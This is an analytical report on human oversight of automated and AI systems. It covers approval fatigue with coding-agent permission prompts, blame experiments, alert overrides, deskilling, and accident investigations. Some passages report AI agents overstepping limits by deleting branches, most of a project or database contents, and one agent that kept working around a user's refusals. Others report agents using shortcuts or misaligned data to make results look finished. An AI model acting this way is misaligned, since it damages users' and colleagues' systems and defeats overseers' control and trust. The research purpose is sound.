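Copying is less evident in ordinary care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessments before seeing a patient. A statistical test could not distinguish their clinical notes from those of doctors who received none. This shows that the doctors kept to their usual practice, but the trial did not plant errors, so it could not measure how many mistakes they would have caught.

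### Why some reviewers comply and others overrule

Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, while the European professionals ignored nearly all of the advice they received. The effort of disagreeing may explain part of this difference. Refusing a command interrupts the work, but choosing applicant A takes no more effort than choosing applicant B. An experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, supports this explanation. Participants who checked AI-suggested labels were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra work. Those who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer. People may therefore approve more often when an interface makes refusal slow, whatever the quality of the AI.

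Reviewers also need their own opinion to weigh against the machine's output. A banker has views about who repays loans, and The Parliament Magazine mentions child welfare experts in Britain who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. But the evidence on expertise is mixed. Experience only partly protected radiologists. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, experienced recruiters accounted for most of the gain with the worse AI but did worse than novices with the almost perfect one, because they kept overruling it.

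In an experiment that its researchers described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn over several rounds to disregard an AI's poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Reviewers at work may have even less chance to learn, because a bad action they approve can go unnoticed for months.

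## Experiments on who is blamed when supervision fails

Elish based the concept of the moral crumple zone on a few famous accidents. In a real accident, it is hard to tell whether people blame operators because of their position or because of what they did. Psychologists can separate the two by writing short descriptions of fictional accidents, called vignettes, and changing one detail at a time.

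These experiments measure different things, and their results need not agree. In most, onlookers judge how much blame somebody deserves. In others, mock jurors decide whether a defendant met a legal standard, which helps to decide liability, the duty to pay. In a few, supervisors report how responsible they feel. Even the same finding of fault can lead to different payments. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an injury worth $100,000 in which the victim is 1 per cent at fault, one defendant 1 per cent and another defendant 98 per cent. Under one American rule, the defendant with 1 per cent of the fault owes $1,000. Under another, called joint and several liability, the victim can collect $99,000 from that defendant alone.

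### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018; journal version 2020) is the best-known test of how people divide blame between a human and a machine. In its main experiment, 786 Americans read about a car with a main driver and a backup driver, whose job was to correct the main driver's errors. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In one story, the main driver stays on course towards a pedestrian and the backup does nothing, so both make a mistake. Participants rated on 100-point scales how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the pedestrian's death. The table gives the average of the two ratings.

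| Main driver / backup | Main driver | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Human / human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Human / machine | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine / human | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Machine / machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

A human sharing the car with a machine got 16 to 24 points more blame than the machine did. The human got about as much blame as when the other driver was also human, but the machine got 10 to 15 points less than it did beside another machine. The human therefore shielded the machine without attracting much extra blame, which is only part of what Elish's metaphor suggests. If a court divided damages in proportion to these ratings, the human would still pay 56 to 59 per cent instead of half.

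When the backup alone caused the death by swerving into a pedestrian, participants blamed machines and humans about equally, giving a machine 84 points and a human 87. They also rated the two as equally competent, so low expectations of machines don't explain why machines were blamed less when both drivers made a mistake. A second study, with 779 people, found the same pattern. A third, with 973, did not find it when the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

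Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, studied a driver who has little chance to respond. They recruited 250 people and gave them a story in which a car has driven itself for a long time when it meets a situation it can't handle and tells the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to do so and the car crashes. Depending on the version, the driver had been paying attention, using the entertainment system, or daydreaming about dinner or a holiday.

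Participants rated the car's responsibility about 65 points below the driver's on a 100-point scale, and the manufacturer's about 56 points below. They recognised that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to take over, but they did not blame the driver less for it. It made no significant difference whether the driver had chosen the distraction or their mind had wandered.

Beckers and colleagues judged that the driver could not reasonably have avoided the crash, based on studies of how badly people take over from automation. They did not tell participants about those studies, and 201 of the 250 participants never or rarely drove a partly automated car. Many participants argued that the driver had agreed to supervise the car by choosing to use it. They might have been more lenient if they had known how hard supervising the car is, but the researchers did not test this.

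People do excuse a human who has no power to intervene. Beckers and colleagues cite several studies in which blame moved to the car or its maker when the car had no steering wheel or override button. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people read about a legal decision in which an AI played a small, moderate or large part. As the AI's part grew, the responsibility they assigned to the human fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, and the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8. Those vignettes stated how much authority the human kept. Onlookers seem to respond more to a person's formal authority than to their practical ability to use it. This puts reviewers of an AI agent's actions at a disadvantage, because they can always press "refuse" but may be unable to tell which actions to refuse.

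### When people blame the machine or its maker

Some experiments suggest the opposite. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked 50 people about a user who tells an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. They rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. Another group read a version in which the user ordered the hacking, and rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47.

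This conflicts less with the driving experiments than it first seems. The user who asked for money made no obvious mistake, and Awad and colleagues also found that people blame a machine heavily when it alone is at fault. People still judged humans more harshly for the same act. A person who decided to hack accounts after an AI asked for money got 94 points, while an AI that did so after a person asked got 74.

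Carro and Lagnado then added a developer that had skipped security tests and a user who left the system unsupervised. Blame for the user fell despite the lack of supervision, while ratings of the AI hardly changed. Blame for the user also fell, from 50 to 28, when the story described the AI as two parts, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans. An operator's share of the blame may therefore depend on how fully an account of the accident describes the system behind them.

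According to *The Double Standard of Ownership*, people often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents. This doesn't contradict the discount that Awad and colleagues found, because they studied how people divide the blame for a single accident. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, which covered the United States, Japan and Germany, found that people blamed a team of a human and a robot about as much as a team of two humans.

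A machine cannot pay damages, so it matters who bears its share of the blame. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 American mock jurors to divide the fault for accidents, such as an AI deleting a company's data, among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI. About 36 per cent gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

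Three jurors in one case had each first assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One then gave the AI's 15 points to the deployer. Another scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, ending with 12 for the victim, 47 for the deployer and 41 for the user. The third ended with 25, 30 and 45, so the deployer's share fell even though the AI's 15 points now had to be divided among the other three parties.

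In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73 per cent), jurors moved some of its share of the fault to the user or the victim and not to the deployer. That count includes jurors who simply scaled up the other shares in proportion. In 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent), or about 7 per cent of all the answers in the study, the user or victim received more than proportional scaling would have given them, at the deployer's expense. Some of those shifts may only be normal variation between two answers to the same question. Jurors therefore often assign some of a machine's blame to people other than the company that deployed it, but only a minority shift a disproportionate share onto the people with less control.

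The evidence is less clear on why some people blame an AI at all. Joo (2024) found in *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine* that people who saw a human-like mind in an AI blamed it more. Joo also warned that companies could use AI as a scapegoat. Nguyen and colleagues, however, found at most a weak link between blaming the AI and seeing a mind in everyday AI systems.

### Doctors who overrule an AI

A radiologist reading scans with an AI's help is much like a reviewer, and can agree with the machine or overrule it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56 per cent of jurors sided with the patient when no AI was mentioned, 50 per cent when the AI had also missed the bleeding,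 and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

The harsher verdict may be fair, since a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning had more information than one who received no warning. In a moral crumple zone, jurors would instead punish the radiologist for going along with the machine's mistake. Here, making the same mistake as the AI seemed to help the radiologist slightly. It helped more when jurors learned how often the AI's all-clears are wrong, which reduced the share of jurors who sided with the patient from a half to a third.

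The verdicts still create a bad incentive to defer to the AI. A radiologist who correctly overrules it gets no credit in court, because nobody sues over a correct diagnosis. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists avoid disagreeing with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". This caution exposes patients to unnecessary tests and worry.

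The same team tested a possible defence with 282 mock jurors. In both versions of the story, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly found no bleeding. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 jurors (75 per cent) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Only 74 of 140 (53 per cent) did so when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Reading a scan before seeing the AI's result may help radiologists to think independently, but in this story the radiologist still missed the bleeding. The jurors were rewarding evidence of effort, and a hospital could provide that evidence by requiring a second reading even if it didn't help patients.

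Rejecting an AI's advice about treatment can also count against a doctor. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked about 2,000 Americans in 2020 to judge a doctor whose choice of chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in the United States and added German adults and German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The table shows how reasonable each group found the decision, on a scale from 1 to 7.

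| Group | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In 2020, an American doctor gained 1.2 points when the AI agreed, whichever dose the doctor gave. By 2023 the gain was 0.4. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, although the two experiments recruited people through different companies. Among Germans, the benefit was statistically clear only for the standard dose when ordinary adults judged, and only for the unusual dose when doctors did. The AI's agreement helped the doctor in all four groups, but the effect is now small in most of them.

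### How responsible the supervisor feels

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 participants supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI blocked actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six and others with four, two or one. In the first nine emergencies, the AI always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they, the system and its developer were for the crash.

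Participants with a single action made better and faster decisions than every other group. They also felt less responsible for the crash and less able to have prevented it. They did not rate the developer significantly differently from the other groups, so they did not shift the responsibility they no longer felt to the company that built the system. Ratings of the system differed between people with one action and people with six, although the paper's summary reports no change.

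Anyone who puts a person in charge of a machine so that somebody will answer for what it does therefore faces a trade-off between safety and that person's sense of responsibility. Blocking all but one action made the drone safer, but the person in charge no longer felt answerable for it. Leaving two or four actions available preserved that feeling, but decisions were no more accurate than with all six.

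The extra safety came from the AI, because anyone who clicked the only available action in the first nine emergencies was certain to be right. A person in that position is useful only if they can tell when the AI is wrong. The experiment did not test this, because the tenth emergency had no right answer. Participants could only accept or refuse, like someone facing a permission prompt, and they refused in about 3 per cent of decisions.

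Participants' sense of responsibility was also a poor guide to their actual responsibility. Nobody could have prevented the last crash, but participants with a choice of six actions felt more responsible for it than those with only one. People with more actions had also made more mistakes earlier, which may have affected their answers. A designer could exploit this effect by offering several actions, none of which would help. Faas and colleagues call these "pseudo-choices" and argue that they should not satisfy laws requiring human oversight.

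Onlookers might not share the supervisor's view, since the people with one action could still reject it. Beckers and colleagues' participants blamed drivers who had the means to intervene but little chance of doing so in time. An operator could therefore feel little responsibility for an accident, so take less care, and still get most of the blame. No experiment here asked both operators and onlookers about the same accident, so the size of the gap between the responsibility operators feel and the blame they receive is unknown.

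### From vignettes to real judgements

Awad and colleagues argue that their results hold outside the laboratory, and cite press coverage of a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, which focused on the driver. A rumour spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence of this. However, the crash helped to prompt the study, so it isn't an independent test of the findings.

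Vignettes leave out much of what happens in a lawsuit. Mock jurors read a few paragraphs and answer alone, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and argue with one another. Tobia and colleagues point out that most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. Vignettes also state as fact what a court would have to establish, such as whether the driver was paying attention. The form of the question may matter too, as *The Double Standard of Ownership* suggests that people might blame an individual more when they rate that person alone than when they rate two parties together.

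Real juries may also think more about money. In some American states, victims who are more than half at fault receive nothing. Nguyen and colleagues cite research showing that juries in those states are less likely to put a victim's share of the fault above half than juries in states with no such cut-off. Their own mock jurors, who saw a live calculation of what each party would pay, rarely moved anyone across a cut-off. The comparison between states could reflect other differences in their courts, but it suggests that vignettes are a better guide to whom people blame than to what a jury will make the blamed party pay.

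## Records of approvals and attention in everyday use

Vignettes and planted errors don't show how people behave on an ordinary working day, when the files, cars or patients are real. Software logs, hospital records and field trials come closer, but they mostly record what a person did. They seldom show whether the person was paying attention, and often nobody has established what the right decision would have been.

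### Approving 97 per cent of prompts

In its August 2026 announcement about auto mode, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. The company thinks this suggests that many people click through by reflex. Its earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives a figure of 93 per cent.

The approval rate alone can't show whether users are paying attention, because it also depends on how many requests deserve approval. Suppose one command in 200 is harmful (an invented figure). A reviewer who reads everything and makes no mistakes approves 99.5 per cent of commands, and one who never looks approves 100 per cent. Real users refuse 3 per cent, more than either reviewer, presumably because they also turn down commands that are harmless but unhelpful. The log doesn't show whether their refusals include the harmful commands.

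Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39 per cent of these plans, so they don't seem to simply agree to whatever it proposes. They often disagree when they have a view on the question. A plan covers the work as a whole, while each prompt covers a single command, and a user can get hundreds of prompts in a day.

The contrast still does not prove inattention, because an attentive user could produce both figures. They may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not for safety reasons, and once they have settled on a plan, most of the commands that carry it out should be acceptable.

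Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, rating how much damage each one did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Across all sessions, the order could be reversed. If, again with invented numbers, the safety systems flagged 1 in 100 manual sessions and 3 in 100 auto-mode sessions, then out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, 63 manual ones and 72 auto-mode ones would contain this kind of harm. Users may also choose a different mode for risky work. The comparison does show that some people who approve actions one by one still end up with serious damage they did not ask for.

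### Turning the prompts off

Settings are better evidence of inattention than approval rates, because a person who has turned a prompt off cannot be reading it. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have either run Claude Code in a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a prompt for a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

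By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had also written a rule that lets some shell commands run without an approval prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five per cent of these rules allow any shell command, and another 43 per cent allow any program in a language such as Python. Since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, Anthropic regards the second kind of rule as practically equivalent to the first.

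The 62 per cent includes people who silenced a single prompt once as well as people who never see any, and some unchecked sessions may run on machines with nothing worth damaging. But these settings make the 97 per cent approval rate more worrying. People have silenced many of the routine prompts, and the least patient users no longer see prompts at all, so the remaining prompts should be less routine than average and the people answering them more careful.

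In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, a user recalls that they often didn't understand what a command was for, got annoyed at having to approve commands, and then gave blanket permission for many common ones. This user was in much the same position as the salesperson asked to approve database commands, for whom reading them wasn't worth the effort.

Some people who turn off approval prompts supervise the agent in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let every action through automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (continuous stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic infers that experienced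 users have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed.

The interruptions only partly support this. About a third of them supplied missing context or corrected the agent, but 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A person who answers every prompt can stop the agent by refusing, so some of the rise in interruptions may be replacing refusals. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks.

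Interrupting an agent works best for mistakes that someone can undo. Anthropic estimates that irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, make up 0.8 per cent of agents' actions through its public API, which other companies use to build on its models. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would take about four that interrupting it later could not undo.

A user working alone who doesn't read approval prompts saves time but bears most of any resulting damage. At work, the damage often falls on colleagues and customers who depend on the affected systems and have no say in whether the user reads the prompts. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a remote code repository, and another that tried to alter a live database.

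### Reports of lost and leaked files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. "YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for letting an agent run without approval. Most of the reports came from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had any effect.

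User review contributed to 105 reports. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do (a few reports involved both). A routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, doesn't show what the script contains. Zhong and colleagues counted two other causes, both more common. The model contributed to 168 reports, and the software that connects it to the computer contributed to 218, often because a filter blocked one way of deleting or reading a file and left another open.

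Such reports can show how a failure happened, but not how often it happens. Hardly anyone posts about a prompt that stopped a deletion, and a user who approved a deletion by mistake may prefer not to say so. The 80 reports are 28 per cent of the total, and a quarter of Claude Code sessions start with the checks off. These similar shares don't show that turning the checks off adds almost no risk, because the reports cover 13 products over two years and many involve no actual accident.

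Among cases with a known outcome, 40 per cent involved damage that nobody could fully repair. One person turned off deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. The user bears a loss like that, but a leaked password or access key can also expose an employer and its customers.

### How programmers say they decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked programmers and other software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent that they skim them, and 21 per cent that they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time.

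Most of them ration their attention. About 77 per cent look more closely when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges, and 64 per cent when it is unexpected. This is a sensible way to use limited time if the prompt shows which requests are risky, but the prompts in the 31 reports that described them as uninformative did not show this.

People tend to overestimate how careful they are. In the survey, 70 per cent said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 14 per cent of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused an obviously dangerous command. The two groups had different tasks, and Salerno and colleagues recruited many of their volunteers through professional contacts and social media, where people with strong views on the subject are more likely to respond. Even so, the gap is wide enough that the survey is better evidence of what practitioners think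 they should check than of what they actually check.

The interviews are more useful for understanding people's reasons, which logs don't record. One programmer said they had three hours to deliver something, so they read none of the agent's work and only tested that it ran before sending it out. The employer gets the faster delivery, and the approvals remain in the programmer's name. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a settled preference, since it may reflect only fatigue or a deadline. A permission system that learned from this programmer's approvals would request approval even less often next time.

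Another interviewee refused several of an agent's requests while debugging. The agent stopped asking but kept working another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. A user who has had that experience has less reason to bother reading the next prompt.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that companies make users the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources for the job, so users risk becoming moral crumple zones. Part of their evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents. When staff there reviewed results closely, they sometimes found that an agent had used a shortcut or misaligned data to produce a result that looked finished. This is good evidence that supervision takes expertise and time, but it does not document anyone taking the blame for an agent's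 mistake.

### Drivers who learn to satisfy the reminder

A car with partial automation steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. Many such cars check the driver's attention by sensing hands on the wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, ran two trials with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which volunteers drove such a car for a month. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes the trials.

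In the first trial, 29 people drove a Volvo with the Pilot Assist system. They were more likely to eat, groom themselves or use a phone with the system on than when driving unaided. The automation may not account for the whole difference, because drivers may have switched it on when the road was easy, and people are more easily distracted on easy roads anyway. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, analysed the drivers in groups of 10, 10 and 9 because the car's software changed during the study. The first two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third, recruited from people who drove a lot on motorways, was distracted more than 30 per cent of the time throughout.

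The second trial followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla with Autopilot. In a little over 12,000 miles they triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. A driver who ignored the first reminder got louder and more insistent ones, and eventually the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The rate of these escalated warnings fell by 64 per cent between the first week and the fourth, while the rate of first reminders rose by 26 per cent. The fall in escalated warnings, taken alone, would have wrongly suggested that the drivers were improving. In the seconds around each reminder, they looked away from the road, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more than they had at the start. They had learned how long they could wait and how small a movement was enough for the sensor.

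Attentive drivers also had to learn the nudge, because about half of the warnings came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers also varied a good deal, with one person accounting for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

Neither trial shows how many crashes this behaviour causes. IIHS calls the effect on safety hard to measure, because a short lapse is less dangerous than a long one, but frequent short lapses may leave little real attention in between. The Tesla trial also did not include drivers without the reminders. The reminders may have kept people more attentive than they would have been without them, even as people learned to get around them.

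The driver enjoys the free time but shares the added danger with everyone nearby. The warnings also create a record that a manufacturer could use against the driver after a crash. That record looks the same whether the warnings held the driver's attention or only taught the driver to respond by reflex.

### Doctors who dismiss alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug on a computer, the software may warn of an allergy, an excessive dose or an interaction with another drug. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings. Poly, Islam and colleagues reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46.2 to 96.2 per cent (*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, 2020). Bell, Garfield and colleagues watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital override 69 per cent of 199 alerts (*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced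 during electronic prescribing*, 2018).

Researchers can learn more from medical records than from the logs of coding agents, because pharmacists and doctors can look up the patient and judge whether an override was right. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the overall share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 per cent. The share depended heavily on the kind of alert. In one outpatient study, 92 per cent of overrides of allergy alerts were appropriate, but only 12 per cent of overrides of drug interaction alerts were.

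Doctors are right to dismiss many alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* checked 382 alerts against medical records and found that 28 (7.3 per cent) were clinically relevant. A doctor who followed every relevant alert and no others would have overridden 93 per cent. The researchers chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the relevant share is probably higher across the whole system.

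Useless alerts may still do harm if they lead doctors to dismiss useful ones. Only five of the 23 studies examined harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects. Severe illness may explain part of this link, since very sick patients take more drugs, trigger more alerts and suffer more adverse effects whatever the doctor does.

The patient bears that harm. The doctor loses time on every alert and leaves a record of having dismissed it. A hospital or software supplier that decides which alerts appear has a reason to show too many, because it loses little by adding an unnecessary one but could be blamed for omitting a necessary one.

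### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Relying on software could also weaken a doctor's performance when the software is absent. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, then used it on some days but not others. Working without the AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

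Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics gave the free places to patients on their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with the AI, up from 795. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study had no data on how long they spent looking. The patients may also have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed, since the reason for the examination was unknown in 37 per cent of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani also cautions against blaming AI alone.

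The results with the AI switched on are another reason for doubt. Doctors then found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, also below the 28.4 per cent before the AI was introduced. They may have lost more skill than the software made up for, but it is equally possible that adenomas were rarer or harder to find throughout the second period. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

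A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before, 26.7 per cent during and 27.2 per cent after. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI. After the AI was withdrawn, their rate did not differ significantly from its starting level, allowing for differences between the doctors.

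This weakens the Polish finding but doesn't overturn it. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error still allows a fall of roughly five percentage points, close to the six-point fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors kept gaining practice during the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using the AI completely, whereas the Polish doctors alternated between working with it and without it. Doctors who expect to have the software back soon may search less carefully in the meantime than doctors who have to manage without it.

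If skills do fade, the clinic still has the AI's help on most days. The burden falls on patients whose doctor has to work without it, for instance when the system breaks down, and they are unlikely to know that their doctor used to find more.

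## Accident investigations and trials

Logs and field trials seldom show the consequences of a lapse of attention. After a serious accident, investigators can often reconstruct events second by second from flight recorders, cameras and sworn testimony. Courts may then decide separately who pays. American transport investigators name the "probable cause" of a crash to help prevent another, and their finding does not settle anyone's legal liability.

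### Three Mile Island

The reactors at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, had automatic safeguards that shut them down and supplied cooling water when something went wrong. The operators' job was to watch these systems and step in if they failed. Early on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from one reactor. The reactor shut down within seconds. A relief valve opened as designed to release pressure, but it jammed open and cooling water drained out.

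The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were refilling it. More than a third of the core melted. More than two hours passed before anyone closed off the leak, so the operators had time to correct their mistake, but they lacked the information to recognise it. No instrument showed the water level in the reactor. As Elish explains, the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. A light on the control panel showed only that the relief valve had received the signal to close, and they took this to mean the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes.

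Elish argues that the operators became a moral crumple zone because press coverage focused on their mistakes. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed it "primarily" to human error. An Associated Press story mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks but had not shut the reactor down, and they had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

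The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, wrote that without "human failures" it would have been a minor incident. Elish quotes this as an example of blaming the operators. But the commission also said that these failures included those of managers, designers and regulators. It found that the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had known about a very similar event at an Ohio plant in 1977, when a relief valve stuck open and operators cut back the water. One of its engineers had urged the company in writing to warn customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

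The commission's account is less favourable to the operators than Elish's on one detail. Elish writes that nothing in the control room showed that workers had left some backup valves closed after a test. The commission reported that there were two lights for these valves, but that a maintenance tag hid one and nobody noticed the other for eight minutes. It concluded that this delay did not significantly affect the outcome.

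The operators at Three Mile Island got much of the public blame for the accident, but others paid most of the costs. Insurers paid $25 million in 1981 to settle claims by local residents and businesses. The company that ran the plant pleaded guilty in 1984 to a criminal charge over inaccurate leak tests before the accident. Prosecutors did not charge the operators over their handling of the accident.

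### Air France Flight 447

On an Airbus A330, computers normally override any movement of the controls that would make the plane stall. A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. If the computers lose reliable information, they hand control to the pilots, who must then fly without that protection. This happened on 1 June 2009, when ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot switched off, and one of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The plane hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

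The pilots clearly made mistakes. Lowering the nose is the basic remedy for a stall, and Elish notes that more than a minute after the autopilot switched off, they still had over 30,000 feet of height in which to do it. About a dozen earlier crews of similar Airbus planes had lost their speed readings to ice and landed safely. In Holmstrom's terms, the pilots' care affected the odds of a crash.

The cockpit made the right action harder to recognize, though. A recorded voice repeated the word "stall", but when the nose rose further, the computer rejected the sensor reading as invalid and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose brought the reading back into the valid range and set the warning off again, so the correct action appeared to cause the problem. The two control sticks also moved independently, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. At one point, one pushed forward while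 the other pulled back.

French investigators concluded that ice had started the chain of events and that the crew's responses had led to the crash. They also criticised the crew's training and the information the aircraft gave the crew. Elish observes that American news outlets led with the pilots, and that CNN waited until the second half of its story to report that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. When an earlier Airbus with similar controls came out, an expert had told a newspaper that its computers would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

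Elish argues that the pilots had enough information to react, but that the system had left them poorly prepared to use it. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus planes, where pilots monitor more than they fly. They had not practised flying by hand at cruising altitude without speed readings. Air France could have paid for that training, so the pilots were partly blamed for lacking a skill that their employer had not taught them.

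Air France and Airbus stood trial in Paris for involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In April 2023, the court found that both companies were negligent but acquitted them because it could not establish with certainty that their negligence had caused the crash. Prosecutors appealed and asked for convictions at a second trial in 2025. The maximum fine was €225,000 for each company, so the trials were mainly about blame.

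### The Boeing 737 MAX

A safeguard caused two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The plane's larger engines changed how it handled near a stall, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the angle was too steep. In October 2018, a false reading from that sensor set off the software repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed within minutes of take-off, killing 346 people in total.

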